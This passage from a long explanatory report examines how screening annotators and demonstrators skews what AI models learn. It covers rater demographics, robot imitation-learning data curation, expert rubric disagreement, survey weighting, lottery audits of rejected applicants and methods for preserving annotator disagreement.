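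These averages cover many dilemmas, so they could hide disagreements that cancel each other out. If young people favored empathy toward friends and older people favored empathy toward colleagues, both groups might still choose the empathetic action equally often overall. Most of the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and the published breakdown doesn't include politics or ethnicity.

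That omission matters for the comparison with Ali and colleagues, who found that emotional-awareness ratings differed by politics and ethnicity but not by gender. They also found no significant difference between Americans and Germans on any of their five qualities. The two studies mostly agree where they overlap. Women and men may judge toxicity differently but give a friend much the same advice.

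In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether demographics help to predict individual ratings. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people in the United States had judged texts for offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment or safety. They then trained Llama 3 8B to predict the rating a particular person would give. One version received only the text, while others also received the person's age, gender, race and education, or an identification number.

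When the model had already seen other ratings from the same person, demographics improved its predictions somewhat, and the person's identification number improved them much more. For people whose ratings it had never seen, demographics added almost nothing. The researchers found that the improvement from demographics came mostly from raters with a rare combination of traits. If only one person in the data was a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identified her, and the model could learn her individual habits. Demographics helped little for raters who shared their description with many others.

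The evidence is mixed. Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein found in 2023 that raters' demographics improved predictions, while raters' identification numbers made them worse. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the datasets or model design may explain the conflicting results. Their own data also lacked raters' politics and religion, which may be more closely related to values than age or education is.

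Demographics can be nearly useless for predicting one person's rating and still affect what a model learns. Suppose 50 percent of women and 45 percent of men prefer the more cautious of two answers, in a pool with equal numbers of each. Guessing that every rater prefers the blunter answer would be right 52.5 percent of the time, and knowing each rater's gender wouldn't improve on that. But with β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, a model trained only on the women would give the cautious answer half the time, while one trained only on the men would give it 12 percent of the time. A bias too small to notice in any individual can add up across a pool because it points in the same direction for everyone.

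The findings of Orlikowski and colleagues count against using demographic quotas as a substitute for measuring raters' values. Since most of the variation is between individuals, a supplier could match the census on age, gender, race and education and still end up with unusually strict raters. The supplier would learn more from a sample of each person's ratings.

It is also not possible to identify a model's raters from its opinions. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared four models from the Qwen and Llama families with people who had labeled harmful posts. The models consistently diverged from the same demographic groups, and the researchers suspect that pre-training text is the cause. They didn't change the raters in any model's training, so their results can't separate the effect of the raters from that of the pre-training text. But if a chatbot's judgments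 about hate speech don't reflect some group's views, hiring different raters may not fix the problem.

### Experiments on the screen itself

No published experiment appears to have varied a screen, trained a model on each resulting pool and compared the models. Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators and found that this flipped majority verdicts, but they did not train any models. Ali and colleagues trained models but varied the raters' demographics, which a screen changes only indirectly.

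The study also screened its own raters. Participants needed an approval rating above 95 percent from earlier work on the recruitment platform. The researchers then removed about a quarter of the people they recruited for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes or giving suspiciously uniform answers, such as the same rating for all five qualities. Some of those people may have been sincere. An attentive rater could reasonably answer "strongly disagree" for all five qualities if a bland, evasive reply was free of toxicity and stereotypes but also unhelpful, insensitive and emotionally unaware. Training the seven models with and without the removed people's ratings, while keeping the number of ratings equal, would show whether removing them changed what the models learned.

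## How the choice of demonstrators changes a model's skills

Demonstrators influence what a model can do, while raters mostly influence which behaviors it tends toward. A screen that admits only the best demonstrators raises the average quality of the examples, but it usually also leaves fewer of them, and those come from people who work in similar ways and get into similar situations. Most of the evidence on this tradeoff comes from robotics, because a robot's successes are easy to count.

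### Small errors that add up

A robot trained by behavior cloning learns which action to take in each state, where a state is the position of its arm and of the objects around it. Each action determines the next state. If the robot reaches too far and knocks over a can, and no demonstrator ever knocked one over, the training data contain no example of what to do next, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

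In 2010, Ross and Bagnell calculated how bad this can get. Suppose the robot picks a wrong action with probability e at each step, in states like those in the demonstrations, and the task takes T steps. A robot that always got back on track immediately would waste e × T steps on average. In the worst case it never recovers, so an error at the first step spoils all T steps, an error at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The average waste is then at most

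e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = e × T(T + 1) / 2

which is of the order of e × T². With an error rate of 0.1 percent and 500 steps, which is 25 seconds at 20 actions a second, a robot that recovers immediately wastes half a step on average. One that never recovers could waste up to 125.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared term to the inability to recover from a mistake. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives an example in which behavior cloning can't avoid this kind of growth. But that is a worst case, and many real tasks make recovery easier. For example, a gripper that misses a can may get another try.

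Skilled demonstrators lower e because their movements are consistent and therefore easier to copy. But they seldom drop anything, so they seldom show how to pick it up again. A clumsier person who misses the can, backs off and tries again gives the robot an example of recovery, but behavior cloning copies the whole recording, including the miss. One solution is to disturb a skilled operator's controls at random, so that the operator has to keep making corrections.

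*Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) defines good data as data that keep the trained robot in states its demonstrators also visited. This requires consistent actions and enough variety in what happens after them. In its analysis, a mismatch between robot and demonstrator counts in proportion to the time remaining, so early inconsistencies do the most damage. The paper also found that covering more states didn't always help. Spreading only 100 demonstrations over many situations, for example, leaves very few for each.

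### One skilled operator against six of mixed skill

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) released robomimic, a set of recordings that researchers still use. For each of several tasks, one experienced operator steered a simulated robot by remote control through 200 successful demonstrations. A second dataset has 300 demonstrations from six operators: two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. In the Square task, the robot has to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. The table shows how often robots succeeded at this task after ordinary behavior cloning and after a version that also uses recent states.

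| Demonstrations used for training | Ordinary version | Version with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 200 from one experienced operator | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 300 from six operators of mixed skill | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| 100 from the two experienced operators among the six | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 100 from the two inexperienced operators | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| The last two sets combined | 46.7% | 73.3% |

The single operator's 200 demonstrations were more useful than the group's 300. This could be due to skill or to consistency, since one person tends to do things the same way each time.

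Adding the inexperienced pair's demonstrations to the experienced pair's lowered the ordinary version's success by 12 points but raised the success of the version with memory by 7. Memory may help because recent movements indicate which operator's habits the robot is following, though the experiment didn't test this. A supplier needs to know what kind of model will learn from a weak demonstrator to tell whether that demonstrator will do harm.

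### What a weaker demonstration is worth

In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) used the same recordings to calculate how many demonstrations from the inexperienced pair are worth one from the experienced pair. On the Square task, with the usual 25-second limit, the number was 1.55, so 62 demonstrations from the inexperienced pair were worth about 40 from the experienced pair.

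Much of this difference came from speed. When the robots had 100 seconds, the ratio fell to 1.11. Robots trained on 100 weak demonstrations succeeded 35 percent of the time within 25 seconds and 52 percent within 100, while those trained on 100 skilled ones improved only from 55 to 57 percent. In a second task, moving a can between bins, the ratio fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so the weaker operators' demonstrations of that task were also worse for reasons other than speed. A supplier that drops slow demonstrators should therefore check whether the finished model needs to be fast.

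Demonstrations from the two groups were less useful when mixed. If each had stayed as useful as it was in an unmixed set, a half-and-half set for the Square task would have needed to be 1.22 times as large as a set from skilled operators alone to work equally well, but it had to be 13 percent larger than that. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds to attempt the task, robots trained on the mixed set succeeded 47 percent of the time, less than with either group alone. Pooling demonstrations from the two experienced operators also reduced success. With 40 demonstrations, robots that learned from just one of them had 1.8 times the odds of success of robots that learned from both. A plausible reason is that people move at different speeds, so the training data pair the same situation with different actions.

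That is a reason to choose a few similar people when the number of demonstrations is fixed. But when Guo and colleagues added an equal number of weak demonstrations to a skilled set, success rose every time. Weak demonstrations that a developer already owns may therefore be worth keeping, even if new ones aren't worth buying. The inexperienced pair also took almost twice as long per demonstration, so for a new dataset on the Square task they would be cheaper only if their hourly pay were less than a third of the experienced pair's.

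All these figures come from the same four people. Another pair of inexperienced operators could be worth much more or much less.

### Choosing demonstrations automatically

Software can screen demonstrators' recordings as well as the demonstrators themselves. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) mentions a Hugging Face tool that checks each recording for visual clarity, faulty motion and idle time. Several research groups instead judge a demonstration by what a robot learns from it.

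In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on every demonstration, let it attempt the task, and fitted a small classifier to distinguish its successes from its failures. They then used the classifier to drop demonstrations that resembled the failures, and retrained the robot. This raised success rates by 15 to 40 percentage points on four real tasks. In one task, most of the dropped demonstrations showed the operator approaching a strawberry from above, which the robot couldn't copy reliably. All of these demonstrations had succeeded, so a test of whether the operator could do the task would have kept them.

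*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) also started from a robot's attempts, but estimated how the robot's success rate would change if each demonstration counted slightly more in training. In one task, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest lifted and repositioned it first. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked. A robot trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and always failed, whereas robots trained on demonstrations selected using these estimates succeeded 84 to 88 percent of the time. Two other selection methods, which included a measure of demonstration quality, rated the lifting demonstrations lower because they varied more, so sliding stayed dominant and the robots kept failing.

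A faster method needs no new attempts. In *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a pre-trained robot model's predicted movements with the demonstrated ones. They selected demonstrations on which the model's errors pointed in the same direction as its errors on a few examples of the target task. Although the method used no skill labels, 76 percent of the robomimic demonstrations it chose came from experienced operators, compared with 30 percent in a random selection. The success rate was 58.2 percent, compared with 40.9 percent for the random selection. A method that matched demonstrations by visual similarity did nearly as well, at 57.3 percent.

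A stricter comparison was less favorable to automatic selection than those results. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, tested several selection methods on all 300 of robomimic's mixed-skill demonstrations for each task. None of the selected sets did significantly better than the full set.

| Task | Researchers | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucking away a bin, real robot | Agia and colleagues | 0% | 84–88% |
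| Pulling a book from a shelf, real robot | Agia and colleagues | 44% | 84% |
| Filling a cup with jellybeans, real robot | Chen and colleagues | 0% | 20% |
| Placing a nut on a peg, with deliberately mixed methods | Chen and colleagues | 79.9% | 94.4% |
| Ten simulated tasks, using demonstrations of other tasks | Jeong and colleagues | 30.4% | 35.3% |
| Square task, keeping the shortest 75% | Xu and colleagues | 79.7% | 80.4% |
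| Square task, keeping the shortest 50% | Xu and colleagues | 79.7% | 76.5% |

Most of the experiments with large gains used data that included a method the robot couldn't copy or one that failed under the test conditions. The robomimic operators all completed their demonstrations and differed mainly in speed and smoothness. Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any demonstration made the robot worse at the Square task. The simulated test in *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) posed an easier sorting problem, because half of the recordings were failures.

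One selection in *CuraEval* is close to a strict skill screen. It kept the shortest quarter of the demonstrations for the Square task, and 60 of those 75 came from experienced operators. Robots trained on them succeeded 63.0 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for a random quarter and 79.7 percent for the full set. With so few demonstrations, better operators hardly helped, and discarding the other 225 lowered the success rate by almost 17 percentage points.

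Selecting demonstrations for variety can be even worse. When Xu and colleagues kept the quarter of demonstrations that added most to the variety of paths, 51 of the 75 came from inexperienced operators and success fell to 41.7 percent. Many of the paths were probably unusual only because the operators were clumsy.

Some published gains may also come from how researchers test their robots. In *CuraEval*, keeping the shortest three-quarters of the demonstrations at first seemed to raise success from 76.7 to 86.7 percent. Each figure was the best of several scores taken during training, each based on 50 attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores favors lucky ones. When the researchers tested the final version of the same robots on 200 attempts, success was 80.5 percent with all the data and 79.5 percent with the selection. They also changed the random starting conditions, so they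 can't tell how much each change mattered. Such choices could easily produce a five-point gain, but a robot that goes from never succeeding to succeeding more than 80 percent of the time has almost certainly improved.

### When good performers give poor demonstrations

A supplier that can't train a robot on each applicant's work might instead hire the applicants who complete a trial task most often. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well this would work. The researchers asked 18 novices and four experts to put a mug in a box with a simulated robot hand. Some novices saw the hand as it was. Others saw only dots at its fingertips and joints, with either all the dots highlighted or just those on the thumb and index finger.

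The novices with two highlighted fingers succeeded in 441 of 600 attempts, compared with 320 for those who saw the real hand. The researchers then trained robots on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. Robots using a depth camera succeeded within 400 steps 46.3 percent of the time when trained on the two-finger group's data, the worst result of the three novice groups. Robots that instead received the positions of the dots and the mug succeeded 57.3 percent of the time with the same group's data, the best novice result.

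The experts' data were 12 to 16 points better than the two-finger group's in both cases, so expertise mattered. But even among novices, the people who did the task best didn't always provide the best training data. Each group had six people, so chance differences between individuals could explain some of this.

### How a model can outperform its demonstrators

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate people, but the model can become better than the best of them if they make different mistakes.

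In the earlier jury-theorem example, three people are each right 70 percent of the time. Their majority vote is right 78.4 percent of the time if they err independently, but only 70 percent of the time if they all make the same mistakes.

A model that has learned from all three doesn't hold a vote, but it can produce much the same result. It learns how often demonstrators chose each option. A setting called *temperature*, τ, then controls how strongly it favors the most common one:

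P(option) = p^(1/τ) / sum of p^(1/τ) over all options

where p is the probability the model learned. Suppose 40 percent of chess players find the best move in some position, and the others split evenly between three worse moves. At a temperature of 1, the model also plays the best move 40 percent of the time. At 0.5 it does so 57 percent of the time, and at 0.1 it does so 99.7 percent of the time, even though most of the players got the position wrong.

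In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on records of chess games. The model sometimes played better than every player in its data. The researchers also proved that sampling at a low temperature can make this possible.

By the same arithmetic, the gain disappears if most of the players make the same mistake, because lowering the temperature then makes the model repeat that mistake more consistently. The robot with the recycling bin had a similar problem, since it always used the more common method and that method had stopped working.

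A screen can select more accurate demonstrators and still make the model worse if those demonstrators tend to make the same mistakes. When three people are each right 70 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority answer is right 78.4 percent of the time. That is better than the majority answer of three people who are each right 75 percent of the time but share every mistake, which is right only 75 percent of the time. Real groups fall between these extremes. If the three people who are right 70 percent of the time shared a single answer on half of the questions and answered the rest independently, their majority answer would be right 74.2 percent of the time.

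Like majority voting, a low sampling temperature makes rare answers even less likely to appear, including those that only the most knowledgeable person gives.

### From robots to chatbots

A chatbot's answer is also a sequence of steps, and each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. If the model had a 0.1 percent chance of going wrong at each fragment of text, an answer of 1,000 fragments would contain at least one error 63 percent of the time. What happens after an error depends partly on whether the model has learned to correct mistakes.

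Expert demonstrators may rarely show a model how to recover from mistakes. A mathematician who writes a clean solution leaves out the false start that came before it, and a reviewer who deletes false starts from a worker's step-by-step reasoning removes examples of recovery. This is an inference from research on robots. A chatbot may depend less on its demonstrators for these examples than a robot does, because it may already have seen many corrections during pre-training.

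The tradeoff between a small expert set and a large mixed one is harder to measure for chatbots. OpenAI, for instance, didn't train a second InstructGPT on the work of people who had failed its labeler test. A fair comparison would keep the topics and budget the same and vary only how strictly the developer screened the writers. No one appears to have published such an experiment. The robot results suggest that it should also include a model trained on everyone's work, because a model trained on a selected set can perform better than one trained on a random set of the same size but worse than one trained on all the data.

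### Experts who disagree about a rubric

Two qualified people can apply the same rubric differently. *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, had pairs of experts mark whether answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion in 101 tasks. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.589. If answers met about half of the criteria, the experts would have disagreed on roughly one criterion in five.

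Two of the three AI judges in the same test agreed with the experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other, with agreement scores of 0.603 and 0.605. A model grader's scores would therefore look about as reliable as a second expert's, but they couldn't be used to determine which expert was right when experts disagreed.

More precise wording doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model splits a rubric into small criteria, finds those on which several AI judges disagree, and clarifies them. The judges then agreed more with each other but no more with people, presumably because they had come to share an interpretation that differed from the human one.

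Many projects can't detect disagreement between experts because only one expert looks at each answer. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) used one expert from the relevant dialect community for each answer. Most of its criteria deducted points for errors, so a lenient grader who overlooked errors would give higher scores. With a rubric like that, a screen that happened to favor strict graders would lower every model's scores even if the criteria stayed the same.

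Experts can also agree on all the facts and still want different things. For example, two lawyers might write rubrics for summarizing a contract, one giving six points for covering the risks and four for brevity, and the other doing the reverse. A thorough summary that covers every risk but earns only 30 percent of the brevity points would score 7.2 on the first rubric and 5.8 on the second. A short summary that covers half of the risks and earns all the brevity points would score 7 and 8. Training on the first rubric therefore favors thorough summaries and training on the second favors short ones, so what the model learns depends on which lawyer passes the screen, even though neither has made an error.

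### When a strict screen is worth it

Strict screening makes the most sense when a task has one correct method and mistakes have serious consequences. In one experiment, Agia and colleagues had a robot tie a figure-eight knot around a cleat, which requires precise handling of the rope. Selecting demonstrations raised success by 38 points on average, and including a measure of their quality raised it further. Calculating a drug dose is similar, because adding people with bad arithmetic to the pool of demonstrators would make it more varied but no better.

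When the examples are repetitive, a supplier can also reject most of its applicants without losing much. For the simplest robomimic task, lifting a cube, Agia and colleagues needed only about 15 percent of the demonstrations to get the best results.

The same screen is riskier for work with many valid methods or changing conditions, such as advising people in unfamiliar legal situations. In such work, a demonstrator who looks inconsistent may be the only one who shows what to do when the usual method fails, as with the lifted recycling bin. A supplier could still reject careless work, but it would need to avoid mistaking an unusual method for carelessness.

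Whether to filter demonstrations also depends on the stage of training. Chen and colleagues recommend their filter for the final stage but advise against it in pre-training, where a wider range of examples may help. Selection can still be necessary after broad pre-training. Agia and colleagues fine-tuned a general-purpose robot model that had been pre-trained on a large and varied dataset, and it still picked up poor habits and brittle methods from demonstrations that their selection method would have removed.

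## Ways to detect and correct a skewed pool

The cheapest remedies use only the people already in the pool. A developer can change how much weight each person's responses get, but this doesn't reveal how the rejected applicants would have responded. To learn that, the supplier has to let some of them do the work.

### Weighting and quotas

Suppose a pool has 900 raters from group A and 100 from group B, while the target population has equal numbers of each. The standard survey remedy, *post-stratification*, gives each person a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. Members of A get 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 and members of B get 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The two groups now count equally, but half of the result depends on only 100 people. Kish's formula gives the loss of precision:

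effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 1,000² / 2,778 = 360

The 1,000 raters are therefore about as informative as 360 raters in a balanced pool.

Corrections can be mild. *KorNAT* (2024), which tests language models on Korean social values, used an online survey in which 11.47 percent of respondents were 60 or older, compared with 19.96 percent of the population. Correcting for age alone would mean counting each of them about 1.7 times. Weighting on many traits at once is harder. *balance* (2023), which describes a weighting program, notes that each combination of traits needs enough respondents. Five age bands, two sexes, four levels of education and four regions make 160 combinations, so a pool of 1,000 would average about six people in each, and some would probably have none.

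In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether weighting helps a trained model. They simulated two equally common types of annotator, a strict type and a lenient type, with the strict type more likely to call a tweet offensive. An unbalanced dataset had six labels per tweet from the lenient type and three from the strict type, and the researchers corrected it by copying each strict label once. They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to predict the labels.

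Models trained on unbalanced data were worse at estimating what share of people would find a tweet offensive, and copying labels reversed most of that decline. The models' accuracy on yes-or-no answers barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which was rarer, copying labels didn't clearly help across all tweets, though it seemed to help on the most contested ones.

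In this simulation, the type of annotator fully explained the skew. A real screen also selects within groups. Suppose half of group B's applicants object to a certain word, and the screen passes 10 percent of the objectors and 30 percent of the others. Objectors then make up 25 percent of B's members in the pool. Weighting B's members more heavily gives the group more influence, but objectors still make up 25 percent of it instead of 50.

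A quota that reserves half the places for group B has the same limit. It restores the precision of a full 1,000 raters, but all of them have still passed the screen. If the supplier fills the quota by lowering its cutoff for B, the distortion should shrink somewhat, because the screen rejects fewer of B's applicants.

### Admitting rejected applicants at random

In the invented interview from the section on selection, the supplier admits 400 of 10,000 applicants. To audit this screen, the supplier could pay a few hundred randomly chosen applicants from the 9,600 it rejected to do the same tasks as the admitted raters, with the same instructions and time limits. Whoever checks the work shouldn't know which group it came from. The tasks should include both questions with indisputable answers and questions of judgment.

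If the rejected applicants do worse than the accepted ones on the indisputable items but judge contested answers the same way, the screen selects for skill or care. If they do equally well on the indisputable items but judge contested answers differently, it selects for values. The supplier can also estimate the views of all applicants, because it knows each rejected person's chance of being picked in the lottery. Weighting alone can't do this after a fixed cutoff.

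The number of people needed depends on the size of the difference. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance level, the audit needs about

people in each group = 15.7 / d²

In the example, the admitted raters are 0.224 standard deviations stricter than the rejected applicants, so the audit needs 313 people from each group. This assumes that each person answers enough questions to measure their strictness well. If the supplier cares about a single yes-or-no question, the numbers are larger:

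| Share of each group answering yes | Difference | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 10 points | About 390 |
| 50% and 55% | 5 points | About 1,560 |
| 50% and 52% | 2 points | About 9,800 |

Paying 313 rejected applicants $50 an hour for four hours each would cost about $63,000. Those figures are close to what Mercor's advertisements and trial tasks suggest. The total is less than 2 percent of what Mercor paid its contractors per day in mid-2026. Detecting a five-point difference on one question would cost about $310,000. Including admitted raters would add little to the cost if the audit used work they were already doing.

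If the two groups answer differently, the developer can train two copies of the same model, one on each group's answers. The copies should use the same questions, number of people, number of ratings and training settings. About 1,560 replies from each copy would usually be enough to reveal a five-point difference in how often they do something. But the copies might differ only because of which individuals the lottery picked. The developer can estimate this effect by retraining on random resamples of each group and measuring how much the results vary. The audit can reliably detect a gap between the groups if it is about four times the typical variation. If the gap is only twice that variation, the audit needs about four times as many people.

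No one appears to have published an audit like this for annotators. OpenAI's check came close, but it used people who hadn't taken its labeler test rather than people who had failed it. A lottery would also miss some people, because some rejected applicants will decline the invitation and those who closed the tab before applying, as Katya first did, will never get one.

### Hiring systems that explore

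A lottery doesn't use what the supplier already knows about its applicants. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studies a more selective way to try unfamiliar people, using 88,666 past applications for business and data analysis jobs at a Fortune 500 company. The company's recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants on their résumés alone.

An ordinary screening model ranks people by their predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model adds a bonus when that prediction is uncertain. If it predicts the same 10 percent chance for two people, but its training data includes hundreds of applicants like the first and only three like the second, it picks the second. It then uses the outcome to update its predictions.

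| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Ordinary model with quotas by race and ethnicity | About 19% | About 10% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |
| Exploring model without race, ethnicity or sex | 14% | Slightly below 27% |

Li and colleagues blame the quota's poor result on timing. Applicants arrive continuously, so a quota can force the company to pick someone from a group when that week's applicants are weak and turn people away when they are strong. This explanation is probably incomplete. Black and Hispanic applicants took only about a fifth of the places. If the other choices had been as good as before, the overall hiring rate would have stayed near 26 percent even with none of these applicants hired. The quota also fixed the shares of White and Asian applicants,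 which may account for some of the loss. The result is weak evidence against quotas in general.

The company never used either model. Li and colleagues knew the outcome only for people who had been interviewed, and estimated the rest from interviewees with similar résumés. Those estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted promising people in ways the data didn't capture. Because the company had assigned applicants to recruiters at random, the researchers could check for this by comparing strict recruiters with lenient ones. They found that the strict recruiters didn't choose better candidates. A supplier whose human reviewers differ in strictness could use the same comparison to study applicants near its cutoff without running a lottery.

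"Hired" here means that the applicant accepted an offer, which may not reflect how well people work. Neither model visibly learned anything during the roughly 18-month analysis period. But in a simulation where Black applicants' chances of being hired rose over time, the exploring model detected the change much sooner than the ordinary one.

For annotators, exploration would mainly correct a screen's mistakes about who does good work, such as marking people down as raters because they pause. It wouldn't produce a representative sample, because the bonus goes to whoever looks unusual in the data. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and sex from the model, for instance, its bonuses shifted toward Asian applicants, who already made up more than half of the total. And if a supplier defines success as agreement with the developer's gold labels, an exploring model will only get better at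 finding people who agree with the developer.

### Keeping disagreement in the data

A developer can train a model on each annotator's labels instead of reducing them to a majority vote. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a model with shared layers for reading the text and a separate output for each annotator. They tested it on hate speech, with 18 annotators, and on six emotions, with 82. It predicted the majority label at least as well as a model trained only on majority labels. The spread of its outputs also predicted disagreement among annotators better than standard measures of model uncertainty did, so a website could use it to send disputed posts to a human moderator.

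*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that lets the developer decide whose predicted judgments count. A trained model predicts how each person in a dataset would rate a comment's toxicity from 0 to 4. The developer specifies a jury of 12, such as six women and six men, and the program repeatedly draws matching raters from the dataset and combines their predicted ratings.

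The jury model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives one answer for all raters. A version given raters' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so learning individual raters' habits accounted for much of the gain. The standard model was much less accurate for Black raters (1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83), whereas the jury model's errors were nearly equal (0.65 and 0.62).

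Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyze the choices of 16. The moderators gave non-White people 2.9 times their share in the dataset, and their juries changed 14 percent of the program's decisions. They gave non-binary people 31.5 times their share, so a few raters would stand in for many, as in a heavily weighted survey. Every juror comes from the dataset, so a developer can't include anyone the screen rejected.

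Jury learning doesn't work equally well on all datasets. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared several rater models on five datasets. Jury learning was often among the second-best models, but it did much worse on a toxicity dataset with 17,172 annotators. This may be because it learns individual annotators' habits, and only 40 percent of the annotators in that dataset appeared in both the training and test data, compared with at least 85 percent in the others. The researchers' own model, which sends each rating through parts of the network that specialize in different demographic groups, did best on the toxicity data. It did worse than a language model on AI safety ratings, where demographics mattered little.

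General-purpose language models can also predict individual raters. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 15 teams predicted the spread of labels on a text, individual annotators' labels, or both. The texts involved sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and logical inference. One team showed language models examples of each annotator's past labels (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*). The models predicted that person's other labels effectively, and adding up these predictions gave competitive estimates of the overall spread.

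Some work on preference-based training uses similar ideas. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives each rater a personal reward model by blending a few shared models in different proportions, then selects a jury from the raters. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) replaces the single score for an answer with a distribution of scores. The distribution was more likely to have multiple peaks when human raters disagreed, so the model could distinguish a divisive answer from a mediocre one.

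A developer can also train the finished model to match a population's spread of opinion. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on US opinion polls. If 54 percent of people had called education spending a top priority, the model learned to give that answer 54 percent of the time. Jo measured error as the distance the model's answers would have to move along the response scale to match the public's. On questions the model hadn't seen, fine-tuning reduced this distance from 0.22 to 0.13. Adjusting the randomness of the original model's answers by the same amount for every question reduced it to 0.17.

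In a second experiment, Jo trained the model on survey answers from the game show *Family Feud*, and the model lost its ability to write creatively. Such side effects were hard to predict, and a larger model might react differently.

Matching the overall spread can also hide serious errors. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case with two equally large groups. In one, 80 percent of people prefer option A, and in the other, 20 percent do. A model that swaps the two groups' views still matches the overall figure of 50 percent. A developer that wants its model to represent particular groups therefore has to test it on each of them, which requires enough people from each.

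These methods also need a better measure of success. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues point out in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) that most research on preserving disagreement still scores its models against majority labels. A model could therefore score lower because it captured a minority's view perfectly.

### What papers and developers disclose

Outsiders can't check any of this unless they know who the annotators were. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 language technology papers from 2018 to 2025. They extracted the details with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matched the agreed human answers on a test set about 80 percent of the time, roughly as often as two people matched each other.

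| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items annotated | 86.0% |
| Annotation guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Papers also often omitted annotators' pay, demographics and levels of agreement. Those on subjective topics such as hate speech mentioned demographics somewhat more often, but their reporting was no better overall. The true reporting rates may be even lower, because the researchers searched for papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned annotation. In 2022, the main conferences introduced a checklist that asks authors about their annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no large immediate improvement, and reporting improved more slowly afterward than before, perhaps because many authors had already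 adopted the easier items on the list.

Leading AI developers have published less about how they screen annotators since OpenAI and Meta described their tests in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic don't appear to publish how many applicants fail at each stage, or how the judgments of those who fail differ from those of applicants who pass. A developer could report pass rates, the rules for removing people and the number of ratings per person without naming any annotator or revealing its test questions.

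### Objections to admitting and recording more people

The most obvious objection to a lottery is that it takes time and money. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues note that researchers are under pressure to collect data quickly, and suppliers with deadlines surely are too. But the cost depends on the size of the difference the supplier wants to detect, and hardly at all on the number of applicants. A supplier that screens a million people needs about as many audit participants as one that screens 10,000. The supplier could also compare answers first and train models only if it finds a difference, and one audit could cover every project that uses the same interview.

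Privacy is a stronger objection to weighting and rater models than to a lottery. An audit by lottery only needs to record whether each participant passed the screen. Weighting requires personal details such as age and ethnicity, which some annotators will misstate. A model that predicts how a named person would judge political jokes is a profile of that person's opinions, and the company that holds it may also decide whether they keep their job. Asking a small group to label more and more data about itself can also burden its members, especially if the finished product doesn't serve them any better. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) presents a method meant to learn from varied raters without knowing who made each choice, information that many earlier methods require.

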